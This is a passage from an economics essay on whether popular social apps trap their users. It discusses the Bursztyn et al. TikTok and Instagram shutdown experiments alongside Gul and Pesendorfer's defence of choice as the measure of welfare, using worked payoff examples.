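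If everyone wants to match everyone else and all types lean the same way, one equilibrium is best for every type. The 100 students don't all lean the same way, since 60 would rather be without the app and 40 would rather have it.

Conflict can also arise between types who favor the same choice but want to differ from each other. In Volpe's example, two types would each benefit from a medical treatment, such as a vaccine, but each dislikes doing what the other does. If the dislike is strong enough, most of the first type get treated in one equilibrium, and most of the second type do in another. Each type prefers the equilibrium in which most of its own members get treated, and a policy that raises uptake in one type lowers it in the other.

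There may even be no stable outcome to rank, for example if younger students follow older ones onto an app and the older ones leave when the younger ones arrive.

Volpe's welfare rankings rest on an assumption that we can't test by observing choices. He scales the two choices so that, if nobody had a private leaning, everyone choosing one and everyone choosing the other would be equally good. If we fit this formula to Ana's choices in the coordination version, leaving out random tastes, "both use" is worth +1.5 to her and "nobody uses" is worth +0.5, so the trap disappears even though every choice is the same. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether a real campus is in a trap, but it does show how types with sound preferences can rank the stable outcomes in opposite orders.

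### What the failed-aggregation view has to claim

To explain a trap, the failed-aggregation view must claim that sound choices can combine to produce an outcome everyone would abandon if they could decide together. Adding up the wrong figures explains only how an economist could overlook the trap, and correcting the total would not get anyone out of it.

When the 100 students have different preferences, the view supports a weaker conclusion. Sixty of them are right to use the app but would each be better off if nobody did, so they are in a trap without having made any mistake. But abolishing the app would hurt the other 40. To say that the campus as a whole is worse off with the app, a defender of the view needs a rule for weighing the 60 against the 40, and evidence about what the students prefer can't supply one. Even if all 100 payoffs were known exactly, a majority vote would abolish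 the app, while maximizing the total payoff would mean keeping it.

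## The experiments on TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether students like Ana are glad an app exists by offering American college students the chance to shut it down for everyone. The *American Economic Review* published the experiment in December 2025.

The researchers recruited the students through College Pulse, a company that finds college students for online experiments. One group answered questions about TikTok in July 2023. In August and September, other students answered the same questions about either Instagram or, as a comparison, navigation apps such as Google Maps. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or twice rejected the valuation that their answers implied. That left 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users, and 272 users of navigation apps.

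### Putting a price on leaving

The researchers used a method that gives people a reason to answer honestly. Suppose Ana would need at least $30 to give up TikTok for four weeks. She states the least she would accept, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is above her stated minimum, she gives up the app and gets the full offer. If it is below, she keeps the app and gets nothing. Claiming to need $50 can't raise her payment, but it could lose her an offer of $40 that she would have been glad to take. If she claims to need only $10, she could end up giving up TikTok for $20, which is too little for her.

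The researchers didn't ask for the figure outright. They asked whether a student would leave for one sum, then for a higher or lower one, until they had narrowed her answer to a range of $20. After a practice round about Uber, each user valued three ways of leaving for four weeks:

1. She leaves alone, and nobody else at her university does.
2. She leaves after the researchers have also offered the other participating students money to leave.
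3. All participating students at her university leave, including her.

The first valuation measures her individual surplus. The third roughly measures her product-market surplus, since people outside the study would still be on the app.

For the third valuation, the researchers told students that one of them, picked at random, would decide for everyone. Each student first chose between a shutdown and no change, with no money involved. If she chose the shutdown, they asked whether she would still choose it if she could instead keep the app and be paid, say, $40. A student who said yes was giving up $40 to have the app gone. If the deciding student later went back to the app, the shutdown would end for everyone, so she couldn't remove the others and stay on herself. The others would get just enough money to make up for their loss, so concern for them should not have swayed her.

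The researchers said they would carry out the second or third option, chosen at random, only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at that university. They didn't reach that share at any university, so there was no mass shutdown. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception, because the wording suggested that a shutdown was likely. They saw no other practical way to give students a real incentive when valuing a shutdown.

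### What the students chose

| Average value for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users | Navigation app users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | need $55 | need $47 | need $49 |
| Leaving when others are also asked to | need $39 | need $37 | need $41 |
| Everyone leaving | would pay $24 | would pay $6 | need $17 |

By the standard measure, shown in the first row, both social apps benefit their users a lot. About 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users wanted to be paid to quit on their own. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the app's existence, meaning they chose the shutdown even without payment.

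Students who did not use the apps favored shutting them down even more strongly than users did. Among TikTok non-users, 83% chose the shutdown, and the average non-user would pay $65 for it. The Instagram figures are 56% and $39, but they come from only 25 students. The TikTok answers are the experiment's most direct evidence of harm to non-users, because these students don't have to imagine living without the app.

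The Instagram result is weaker than the TikTok one. Instagram users would pay $6 on average for a shutdown, but their answers vary so widely that the margin of error is about $14 either way, so on average they might instead need to be paid to accept one. The median Instagram user would need about $10 to accept a shutdown, while the median TikTok user would pay about $10 for one. But for both apps, the average falls sharply between the first valuation and the third, and a large share of users would rather have everyone off the app.

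### Would an agreement to quit hold?

We can use the three averages to fill in a payoff table like Ana's, where a campus without the app is worth zero. The average TikTok user gets −24 from using the app while others do. She would need 55 to quit on her own, so being the only one without it is worth −79 to her. If the second valuation describes a campus where the others have quit, using the app there is worth +39.

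| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| **Average user stays on** | −24 | +39 |
| **Average user leaves** | −79 | 0 |

For Instagram, the same calculation gives −6 and +37 for staying on, and −53 and 0 for leaving.

These payoffs match the Prisoner's Dilemma version of Ana's case, in which each student would go back to the app once the others had left. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that helping students coordinate may not be enough to get them off the app. They suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few on campus who can still follow what happens there.

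The averages could mislead, because the first two valuations had a floor. The researchers couldn't charge students for deleting their accounts, so a student who would have paid to leave counted as −$10. The shares of students are safer to use. 72% of TikTok users still wanted money to leave in the second valuation, and 60% chose the shutdown in the third. These shares add up to 132%, so at least 32% of users did both. So more than half of the TikTok users who want a shutdown would still want payment to leave after the others had been offered money to go. For Instagram, the same calculation gives at least 15% of users, or about a third of those who want a shutdown.

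One weakness is that students may have expected many of the others to turn the money down. Their second valuation would then apply to a campus where only slightly fewer students used the app, and their wanting payment to quit would be weaker evidence of how they would value it if everyone else had left.

The payoff table also conflicts with part of the 2026 brief, in which Bursztyn and colleagues treat the drop from $55 to $39 as a measure of how much users benefit from one another. The drop shows only strategic complementarity, which was also present in Ana's case, even though Ben's joining made the app worse for her. In the table, others' use likewise lowers the average TikTok user's payoff, from +39 to −24 if she stays on and from 0 to −79 if she leaves.

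### Where the answers disagree

The researchers also asked, with no money involved, whether students would prefer to live in a world without the app. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes, though 60% had chosen the shutdown. More Instagram users preferred a world without the app (57%) than chose the shutdown (46%).

The shutdown would have covered one campus for four weeks, while a world without the app would be permanent. A TikTok user might like a month off with her friends but not want to lose the app for good. The answers about navigation apps fit this explanation. Only 5% of students would prefer a world without these apps, but 25% ranked everyone quitting above both quitting alone and nobody quitting.

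That doesn't explain why the Instagram result is the opposite. Instagram relies more than TikTok on existing friendships, and students estimated that only 60% of their mutual friends there were in college. If the app were shut down on campus, their other friends would still be posting there, whereas in a world without Instagram they would have no posts to miss. This explanation is a guess that the experiment doesn't test. For both apps, students who preferred a world without the app also valued its existence much less in the paid question, so the two questions seem to measure something in common.

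The students' rankings also conflicted with their choices about money, which bears more directly on whether they choose well. The researchers asked them to rank three outcomes: everyone at their university leaves, only they leave, or nobody leaves. Everyone leaving was the most popular first choice, picked by 40% of TikTok users and 49% of Instagram users. But 33% of TikTok users and 29% of Instagram users ranked leaving alone first, which they could have done that day for free. When money was involved, only 8% and 14% were willing to leave alone without payment.

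If the rankings are right, many students use the app even though they would rather quit while everyone else stays on it. Their use would then be poor evidence of their conditional preference, although the failed-aggregation view assumes that use reveals it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the ranking question included no payment or time limit. The paid version also required students to share their account names and upload screenshots of their phone use, so part of the money they asked for may have been compensation for the nuisance.

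### Why they stay

The researchers asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it, then sorted the written answers into categories.

| Reason mentioned | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | 40% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 31% | 21% |
| Addiction or lack of self-control | 33% | 11% |
| Information | 16% | 15% |
| Productivity or convenience | 6% | 8% |

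In their 2026 brief, Bursztyn and colleagues describe fear of missing out as the "primary motivation" of the students who mentioned it. But one answer could fall into several categories, so the figures show how many students mentioned each reason, not which reason mattered most. The figures also exclude users who were glad the app existed.

Addiction is a reason to doubt that TikTok use is good for the user, but that reason applies whether or not other people use the app. A student who can't stop scrolling would have the same trouble if her friends had never joined. So the TikTok answers support the claim that some use is mistaken more than they support the mistaken-preference view, which attributes the mistake to dependence on others.

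Students also described how they would feel if they were the only one to quit. Among TikTok users who preferred a world without the app, 35% mentioned missing out, but 33% said it wouldn't affect them much and 17% expected to benefit. It is odd to want an app gone, expect no harm from quitting it and keep using it. Habit could explain this, or students may have understated how much quitting would bother them because the question was hypothetical.

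### Objections to the experiment

**Students may not have believed in the shutdown.** College Pulse had signed up about 7% of undergraduates on average at the colleges in the sample, so it was unlikely to recruit two-thirds. A student who thinks a shutdown is unlikely has no reason to lie, since her answer matters only if the shutdown happens. But she also has little reason to think hard about her answer, and she risks little by using it to express disapproval of TikTok.

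The Instagram students put the chance of reaching two-thirds at 45% on average, though some may have given a high figure to please the researchers. Students who thought the shutdown more likely valued the app's existence no more highly than the rest. If the result came from students voicing disapproval because they doubted the shutdown would happen, we would expect those who thought it more likely to be more careful about giving up money.

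**Students may just dislike phones or technology companies.** A student could want Instagram gone because she is tired of watching her friends stare at screens. Navigation apps are on the same phones and also come from large companies, but they are unlikely to make non-users feel excluded. People who use navigation apps put a positive value on the apps' existence, so the questions don't lead people to ban whatever they are asked about.

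However, the average value of navigation apps was also lower, by $32, when everyone left than when one person left alone. For Instagram, the difference was $53. If the whole $32 comes from a general dislike of technology or a quirk of the method, and the same amount applies to the social apps, removing it would raise the average value of Instagram's existence from −$6 to about +$26, and TikTok's from −$24 to about +$8.

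That correction may be too harsh. A student who is bothered by her friends' phones is worse off because of them, and navigation apps may also do some harm to non-users. But the comparison is evidence mainly that Instagram harms non-users more than navigation apps do, and is weaker evidence that Instagram leaves its average user worse off.

The first and third valuations used different scales. Students could report a negative value, down to about -$200, only in the third, which could have lowered its average relative to the first. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues recoded all students who needed no payment to quit on their own as if they would have paid $210 to do so. The average valuation for quitting on their own was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, well above the averages for a shutdown.

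The sample is narrow, with students averaging 21 years old and women making up 72% of the active users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%. The participants' answers therefore probably understate Instagram's popularity, but a large share of users would still rather it didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues say they can't estimate the average value of the apps to all college students, let alone to older adults or children.

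A campus shutdown would leave most of the network in place, because friends elsewhere and students who didn't take part would still be on the app, and the researchers told participants to expect 90% compliance. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because students would still miss what people on the app were posting. If so, a world without the app should be more popular than a campus without it. That was true for Instagram but not for TikTok, though the lack of an end date may have put TikTok users off.

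**Friends might move to another app.** In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that people value other social apps substantially more when a ban removes all TikTok users than when they alone deactivate TikTok. Some students who would shut down TikTok may therefore be picturing their friends together on Instagram. If so, their answers would be weak evidence about a campus without social media. In the original experiment, students with only one platform valued its existence even less than the others did. That counts against this explanation, but there were only 6 such students for TikTok and 17 for Instagram.

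### How each view reads the results

Many students would give up money to have the app shut down, and that choice supports the failed-aggregation view. A critic who says that daily use reveals nothing about what students want still has to explain why they would make that choice. A defender can treat both the daily use and the willingness to pay as showing what students want, because a single ranking of social states accounts for both, as it did for Ana. The response of students who don't use TikTok also supports the view. If the harm of being off the app were only imagined by people who had never lived without it, these students shouldn't be willing to pay $65 on average to have it gone.

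A supporter of the mistaken-preference view can accept students' choices about a shutdown and still doubt their decision to keep using the platforms, because only that decision depends on how bad they think it would be to quit while others stay. In their 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues cite research on people's false beliefs about others as one possible explanation for the fear of missing out. The experiment can't show whether the fear is accurate, because it measures what students expect before they leave.

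By the test applied to Ana, the median user of either app would have to overstate the cost of quitting alone by more than about $30 for four weeks, or roughly a dollar a day. Students could easily be wrong by that much. The average TikTok user would have to overstate it by more than $55, which is less plausible but still possible. Paying students to quit alone for a month, then asking how much they would need to do it again, would help settle whether they overstate the cost. If most of them asked for much less the second time, that would suggest they had.

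### Luxury brands, iPhones and later studies

In September 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues also surveyed 500 Americans about other products. Among people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex, 44% said they would prefer a world without any of those brands, as did 69% of people who owned none. Among iPhone owners, 91% would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year, though only 8% would prefer a world without iPhones.

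These answers are hypothetical and could have other explanations. People may want fewer iPhone releases for environmental reasons, and someone who likes one luxury brand may vote against all of them because she dislikes the rest. The iPhone result is also about how often a product changes, so it isn't evidence that owners are in a trap.

Teams that include several of the same researchers have since extended the work. In *Non-User Externalities and Market Power*, Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2025) found that most iPhone and Android users among the college students they surveyed would prefer Apple to remove the green message bubbles. In a paid experiment, iPhone users wanted substantial compensation to have their own messages appear in green. In *Non-User Externalities*, Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) report from a survey of 25 product markets that harm to non-users is widespread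 and that its causes differ by product. Neither study independently replicates the TikTok and Instagram experiment. Another team could address the largest doubts about that experiment by repeating it, ideally on a campus small enough to carry out the shutdown.

### From the trap to policy

In their 2026 brief, Bursztyn and colleagues argue most strongly for regulating features that make it worse to be off a platform, such as notifications designed to make people feel they are missing something. They also estimate that a tax on use heavy enough to make everyone in the sample quit would be an improvement, though this is much less certain for Instagram than for TikTok. They don't recommend going that far, because many users value the apps, and the researchers doubt that broad restrictions make sense for adults.

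Bursztyn and colleagues also see promise in groups that agree to limit their own use, though they call it an open question whether such schemes will catch on. Some of them have founded a company, Nomo, which works with retailers and other firms to encourage people to take breaks from social media together, so those researchers have a commercial interest in the idea that people want collective breaks. The second valuation gives a reason for doubt, because about 70% of users still wanted money to leave even when others on campus had received the same offer. A shared break may therefore need some way to keep people from returning, such as an event that is more fun than the app or a deposit they lose if they go back.

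## Gul and Pesendorfer's defence of choice as the measure of welfare

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that when economists call one outcome better for a person than another, they mean that she would choose it. Under this definition, a student's choices can't mislead economists about what is good for her, as they could if they were only evidence of it. Gul and Pesendorfer returned to the subject in *Welfare without Happiness* (2007), and the final version of the 2005 essay appeared in 2008.

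A company with a popular app might like this definition because people choose to use the app. But if users would also choose to get rid of the app together, the same definition counts against the company.

### Welfare by definition

The essay attacks neuroeconomics, which uses evidence about the brain to study economic decisions, along with parts of behavioural economics, which borrows from psychology. Some researchers in these fields wanted to judge policies by how happy they make people, since people often choose things that don't make them happy. Gul and Pesendorfer's reply has five steps:

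1. Economic data are records of what people choose, and economists build models to explain and predict those choices.
2. A person's utility in such a model summarises what she would choose from different sets of options. It does not measure a feeling or the activity of her brain.
3. So "X is better for her than Y" means that she would choose X over Y if she could.
4. A change to an institution, such as a law or a market, improves welfare if the people it affects would agree to it.
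5. Evidence that Y would make her happier doesn't contradict the claim that X is better for her in this sense, because happiness is something else. An economist who still recommends Y wants her to change her preferences, or wants someone in authority to overrule them.

Gul and Pesendorfer call the kind of welfare analysis in step 5 "a form of social activism". They think an economist should take preferences as given and assess how well institutions perform, partly to explain why they exist and last.

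The term "risk aversion", for example, can have two meanings. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, slides for a talk prepared with Pesendorfer, compares two statements about it. In the first, the neuroeconomists Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec trace much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear largely to the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. The second is a 1987 definition from finance, under which a person is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less to her utility than the one before. Brain scans could refute the statement about fear but not the definition, which is about the bets a person would accept.

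The slides treat welfare the same way. The economist's notion of welfare is a definition, not a theory, so nobody can disprove it, though somebody could propose a better definition.

A 2006 comment on Econlib agreed with Gul and Pesendorfer that results in one field can't contradict results in another if the two are about different things, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it objected that they almost write as if economics and psychology had nothing in common by definition.

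Gul and Pesendorfer's argument also gives the failed-aggregation view only limited support, because it relies on a definition. Step 3 guarantees that using the app is better for Ana while Ben uses it, as that view claims, but only by defining "better for Ana" so that the claim could hardly be false. It doesn't show whether Ana would be healthier, happier or more successful if she quit.

### Why heavy use doesn't show benefit

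Ana made the same everyday choices whether the app was a trap or worked like a telephone. Here is how she would respond to two offers while both students use the app.

| Offer to Ana | App that is a trap | Telephone-like app |
|---|---|---|
| **Quit alone** | Refuses, since −5 is worse than −2 | Refuses, since 0 is worse than +3 |
| **Both students quit** | Accepts, since 0 is better than −2 | Refuses, since 0 is worse than +3 |

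Step 3 implies that quitting alone would make Ana worse off in both cases. By the test in step 4, closing the trap would improve welfare, because Ben would accept the offer too, whereas closing the telephone-like app would not improve it.

To infer benefit from heavy use, the company needs the further premise that anyone who would rather use a product than be the only one without it would also rather the product exist. None of the five steps supplies this premise, and it is false in every trap.

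The case for closing the app doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake either. In a trap, each student's use harms the other, so an economist can recommend a shutdown without second-guessing what either of them wants. Gul and Pesendorfer reject a different kind of argument. Gruber and Kőszegi, quoted in the slides, argue that if people's plans conflict over time, as with addiction, a benevolent planner would want to intervene even when nobody's consumption affects anyone else.

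Welfare analysis can help explain an institution as well as assess it. If Ana and Ben would both agree to close the app but it is still running, the economist has to explain why. She may have misjudged what they want, they may have no way to make a binding agreement, or the owner may profit from keeping the app open.

In *Logic is a harsh mistress*, Leeson takes the more extreme position that if people maximize, as every economic explanation assumes, then every institution we observe is efficient. By his argument, Ana and Ben would have closed the app if that had been worth the trouble. If negotiating and enforcing a pact would cost each of them 3, they are right not to bother for a gain of 2. But they would still accept the shutdown if somebody offered it for free. The app can therefore be efficient in Leeson's sense even though its users would agree to remove it.

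### A fashion that everyone would ban

Ten years before the essay, Pesendorfer's *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (1995) presented a model in which people can lose from a product they have good reason to buy. Consumers buy fashionable designs as signals in a "dating game". In a later summary, Pesendorfer explains that a design can signal a trait such as wealth as long as its high price keeps other people from buying it. The designer then lowers the price to sell to more people, and the signal loses its value. Once enough people own the design, the designer launches a new one. Pesendorfer gives conditions under which a ban on fashion would make all consumers better off.

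A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Half the people in a town are high types, half are low types, and everyone would rather date a high type. Dating a high type for a season is worth 10 to a high type and 6 to a low type, while dating a low type is worth 0 to anyone. Without fashion, people pair up at random, so on average a high type gets 5 a season and a low type gets 3.

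Now a designer introduces a jacket that lasts two seasons. People with the jacket date only each other, and people without it do the same. The jacket costs 8 in the first season and 1 in the second.

| | High type | Low type |
|---|---|---|
| **First season** | Buys: 10 − 8 = 2 | Goes without: 0 |
| **Second season** | Already owns one: 5 | Buys: 3 − 1 = 2 |
| **Total with fashion** | 7 | 2 |
| **Total without fashion** | 10 | 6 |

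Nobody in the town is making a mistake. A high type who waited for the lower price would get 0 and then 4, for a total of 4 instead of 7. A low type who bought early would get −2 and then 3, for a total of 1 instead of 2. By the second season everyone has paid for a jacket, and people pair up at random again, as they would have without jackets.

By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare, each purchase makes the buyer better off, given what other people are doing, and a ban would make all the buyers better off. We can explain both effects without assuming that the buyers' preferences are mistaken.

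But the designer would object to the ban. For each pair of a high type and a low type, the designer takes in 9 and the consumers lose 7. In a working-paper version of the model, Pesendorfer assumes that a new design has a fixed cost but that each copy costs nothing to make. If the jacket's design cost is less than 2 per pair, the designer's profit is more than 7, so the consumers couldn't compensate the designer for stopping and still be better off. If the design cost is between 2 and 9, the designer still makes a profit, but the consumers could pay the designer to stop and be better off. Pesendorfer's result is only about consumers, while step 4 is about everyone the change affects. The owner of a social platform would have the same objection to a shutdown.

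Coelho, Klein and McClure (2004), in *Fashion Cycles in Economics*, argue that Pesendorfer's story doesn't fit the facts and that it isn't clear what the model is meant to explain. Their criticism matters for explaining why fashions change. But even an unrealistic model can show what is needed here, which is that a product's existence can leave all its buyers worse off even though they choose well.

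### Temptation without mistakes

Gul and Pesendorfer allow economists to take ideas from psychology, as long as they turn them into claims about choice. The slides give the example of David Kreps's 1979 model of people who like to keep their options open. In ordinary demand theory, a set of options is worth as much as its best option. Suppose a man has an even chance of winning a lottery. An expensive car is worth 10 to him if he wins and −10 if he doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If he has to decide before the draw, either decision is worth 0 on average, but if he can wait, he buys the car only if he wins, which is worth 5 on average. An economist can therefore measure the value of flexibility by how much the man would pay to put off the decision. Kreps extended the idea to people who are unsure of their own future tastes.

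In 2001, Gul and Pesendorfer published a model of temptation, in which a person may want fewer options. Suppose an evening of reading is worth 5 to Ana if her phone has no social media app. If the app is there, scrolling is worth 3 and reading is worth only 2, because she has to keep resisting the app while she reads. She scrolls whenever she has the app, but beforehand she would pay up to 2 to have it removed. Many psychologists would say she has a self-control problem. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she prefers a phone without the app, and she chooses the best option available with whichever phone she has.

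This lets us distinguish temptation from a collective trap. Someone whose only problem is temptation should be glad to lock herself out of the app while everyone else stays on it. But only 8% of TikTok users in the experiment would leave alone without payment, while 60% chose the campus-wide shutdown. Unless temptation was already affecting students' answers, it can't by itself explain most of the support for a shutdown.

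Even so, a student who pays for a lock may be wrong about how hard the app would be to resist. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that every conclusion about welfare depends on some assumption that choices can't confirm.

### The tourist and the taxi

Like Gul and Pesendorfer, the philosopher Daniel Hausman opposes replacing preferences with happiness in welfare economics. But Hausman (2010) denies that whatever people choose is better for them. One of his examples is a tourist who steps in front of a taxi. Suppose the tourist looked the wrong way because cars drive on the other side of the road in his country. He chose to step out, but this was clearly worse for him than waiting.

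A defender of the definition might say that we have misdescribed the tourist's choice, and that he chose to cross an empty road and was right to prefer that to waiting. Hausman also discusses this reply, and its weakness is that the road wasn't empty. To describe the choice this way, an economist has to know that the tourist believed the road was empty. His step doesn't show that, because a man who wanted the taxi to hit him would have taken the same step.

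The best reply relies on the word "would" in step 3. If somebody had shouted a warning, the tourist would have waited, so waiting was better for him by his own standards. This gives the right answer, but it means that a person's actual choice can be a mistake. The economist also has to decide which of the tourist's beliefs to correct before she asks what he would choose.

That decision changes the conclusion about Ana. Suppose again that she acts as though being off the app alone would be worth −5 to her, when it would really be worth −1. If the economist goes by what she chooses now, using the app is better for her, but if he goes by what she would choose after learning the truth, quitting is better, because it is worth −1 and using the app is worth −2. Gul and Pesendorfer could say that Ana has a false belief and not a mistaken preference, but they would then have to agree with the mistaken-preference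 view that her daily use is poor evidence of what is good for her.

The tourist's error is also easier to correct than Ana's. He will believe a taxi is coming as soon as he sees it, while Ana may not believe that life off the app is bearable until she has tried it for a month. If she then decides to stay off, her choice won't show whether she discovered what she had preferred all along or the month changed her preferences.

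### Evidence other than choice

Gul and Pesendorfer argue that economists should test their models only against choices. They think a theory from psychology adds to economics only if it predicts new behaviour, which economists can then look for.

*"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, a 2015 post on the economics blog Noahpinion, objects with an example from finance. The standard formula for the price of an asset is p = E[mx], where x is what the asset will pay, m is a weight that depends on investors' preferences, and E means the average that investors expect. Suppose a share sells for 80. Investors may expect it to pay 100 but discount that sum because they dislike risk, or they may not mind risk and expect it to pay only 80. The price is consistent with both, but a survey of investors' expectations might show which is true. If the survey helps predict later prices, it is useful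 even by Gul and Pesendorfer's test.

Ana's demand for payment to quit alone is ambiguous in the same way, because she may be overestimating how bad quitting would be. Economists could ask students what they expect to feel, then ask those who quit what they felt. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that paying the same students to quit a second time would reveal any error through their choices alone. That is a fair reply, but economists would still need the survey to give them a reason to run that test.

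Camerer and his co-authors want to use evidence from the brain as well. If fear explains much of people's aversion to risk, knowing what triggers fear should help economists predict when people will avoid a risk. Likewise, if fear of exclusion keeps Ana on the app, knowing what triggers that fear could help them predict when she will leave. Brain evidence seems less likely to settle what is good for her. A scan might show that the app distresses her, but being the only one without it might distress her more.

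In *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, Harrison and Ross defend one branch of neuroeconomics against Gul and Pesendorfer's essay. They argue that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some facts about how people process information but not others. Beliefs are a good example of such facts in a collective trap, since Ana's decision to join the app depends on how many other people she thinks are on it.

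Crawford responds to Gul and Pesendorfer with evidence from games. In the research behind his talk *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, he and his colleagues studied how players search for information before they move. Two students, for example, might both keep using the app. One looks up Ben's payoffs, works out that he will stay and decides to stay too. The other never looks at Ben's payoffs and repeats what she did last month. Only the first student's choice is good evidence of what she prefers given that Ben uses the app.

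An experimenter could also tell these two students apart by changing Ben's payoffs so that he would quit, since only the first student would respond. Gul and Pesendorfer could therefore say that choices are enough. This test works in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, but on a real campus it may be much easier to find out what students pay attention to than to change what thousands of other people want.

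Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, makes the stronger claim that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, and that economists therefore already rely on other evidence. A trap may provide an example. Ana might prefer that Ben quit the app of his own accord rather than because she had it shut down. Nobody can offer her exactly that choice, because if Ben quits on her orders, he hasn't quit of his own accord. An economist could offer her a choice between proposing a pact to Ben and ordering a shutdown, but her answer would also depend on how likely she thought Ben was to agree.

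Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that a preference nobody can ever act on makes no difference to economics. That reply is harder to defend in Ana's case, because her preference affects whether a voluntary pact or a ban would be better for her.

Sen's objection raised the question behind these disputes, which is whether a preference explains choices or only summarises them. Linguists had a similar argument over behaviourism, which explains what people do by their responses to stimuli. Noam Chomsky argued that children's language learning is hard to explain this way. If children learned by random trial and error, they would make many kinds of grammatical mistakes that they in fact hardly ever make. Their actual mistakes make more sense if children are born with some capacity for processing language, even though nobody can observe that capacity directly.

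In the same way, a ranking in Ana's mind would explain both why she uses the app and why she would pay to shut it down. Gul and Pesendorfer can treat the ranking as a convenient way to predict choices, without taking a position on whether it is real. But step 4 depends on what people *would* agree to. If nobody has ever offered Ana a shutdown, something must make it true that she would accept one, and the obvious explanation is that she already wants the app gone.

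### Offers that nobody makes

Ana decides many times a day whether to open the app, but she may never get to decide whether it should exist. The campus-wide payment question was a rare attempt to offer students that choice for real, but no shutdown took place. For most products, economists have only surveys about imaginary choices, the kind of evidence Gul and Pesendorfer's method was supposed to do without. An economist who refuses to use them usually can't say whether a popular app is good or bad for its users.

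Even a real offer might not reveal what Ana wants, because deciding for other people is different from having something happen to them. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* illustrates this with Kőszegi and Rabin's Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. Norma always splits it equally because she doesn't want to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she secretly wishes someone else would give her all of it. Asking her whether she wants someone else to do so wouldn't reveal this, because she would be responsible for that decision too.

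A student who is asked to shut down an app for her whole campus could be in Norma's position. She might want it gone but refuse to take it away from friends who love it. Even though the experimenters promise to compensate the other students, she might still dislike deciding for them. If so, her refusal would make the app look more welcome than it is. Another student might enjoy the power to close the app, which would make it look less welcome than it is.

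Unanimity is a bigger problem, because TikTok users in the experiment split 60 to 40 over the shutdown, like the 100 students who could not agree either to remove an app or to introduce it. Under a strict reading of step 4, an economist can't say that removing TikTok would improve welfare on these campuses, nor can the company say that its arrival did.

The average TikTok user in the experiment would pay for a shutdown, so the users who want one could in principle pay the others enough to accept it and still come out ahead. By step 4, a shutdown with these payments would improve the students' welfare, though a shutdown without them would not. If TikTok's owners count among the people affected, they would also have to accept the arrangement, and the experiment didn't measure what they would lose.

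An economist who wants to judge a change without payments to the people it hurts has to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Noahpinion points out that any rule for doing this is a moral opinion, and argues that choosing one is therefore no different in kind from what Gul and Pesendorfer call activism. One reader replied under the post that the pair defend no such rule beyond approving changes that leave nobody worse off. On that reading their position is consistent, but it offers little guidance on most real platforms, because some people are glad to have them.

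A person's choice can also depend on when she is asked. A student might vote to ban an app from her campus before she arrives, then vote to keep it two years later, once her friendships depend on it. An economist who takes preferences as given can report both votes. But if two years on the app have changed what she wants, defining welfare as what she would choose doesn't settle which vote measures her welfare.

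## How other people's use can change what a person wants

A student may vote to ban an app before she arrives on campus and vote to keep it two years later without any change in what she wants. If she likes to be where her friends are, the app became more useful to her once they were on it. For the mistaken-preference view to hold, living among users must have changed what she wants or how she judges it.

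### Changed payoffs and changed preferences

When Ben joins the app, Ana's payoff from staying off falls from 0 to −5. That changes her situation, but she still ranks the four social states the same way. Now suppose she spends a year among users, and her choices afterwards fit one of two new sets of payoffs. Her payoff when nobody uses the app stays at 0 throughout.

| | Ana in September | June, if she has come to dread exclusion | June, if she has grown attached to the app |
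|---|---|---|---|
| **Both use** | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| **Only Ana uses** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Only Ben uses** | −5 | −8 | −5 |
| **Nobody uses** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both June columns, Ana would need 6 to quit alone, up from 3. If she has come to dread exclusion, she would still pay 2 for a shutdown, so the dread has strengthened the trap. If she has grown attached to the app, she would need 1 to accept a shutdown. Her attachment hides the trap, because an economist who first met her in June would count her among the people who are glad the app exists.

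The economist Samuel Bowles offers a way to tell a new preference from a response to new circumstances. His *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) defines preferences broadly, as reasons for behaviour that last over time and across situations. If an institution has changed someone's preferences, and not only her incentives, the change should also affect what she does where that institution is absent. Ana could transfer to a university where nobody uses the app. If she stops thinking about it within a week, the old campus had changed only her incentives. If she misses it and tries to get her new classmates to join, her preferences have probably changed too.

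### False beliefs about other people

Ana may think her classmates look down on anyone who isn't on the app, when most of them don't care. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) pooled 434 measures of what people believe about others, covering more than a million observations. It found that misperceptions are widespread and mostly in one direction. They are much larger when people judge a group they don't belong to, and they tend to match people's own attitudes.

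People's estimates of others' attitudes are linked to their own, so it is hard to predict which way Ana will err. A student who loves the app will probably overestimate how many others love it. One who wants it gone might overestimate how many agree with her, and so expect more company off the app than she would get. The finding that people misjudge each other therefore doesn't show that students in a trap overestimate what they would lose by leaving.

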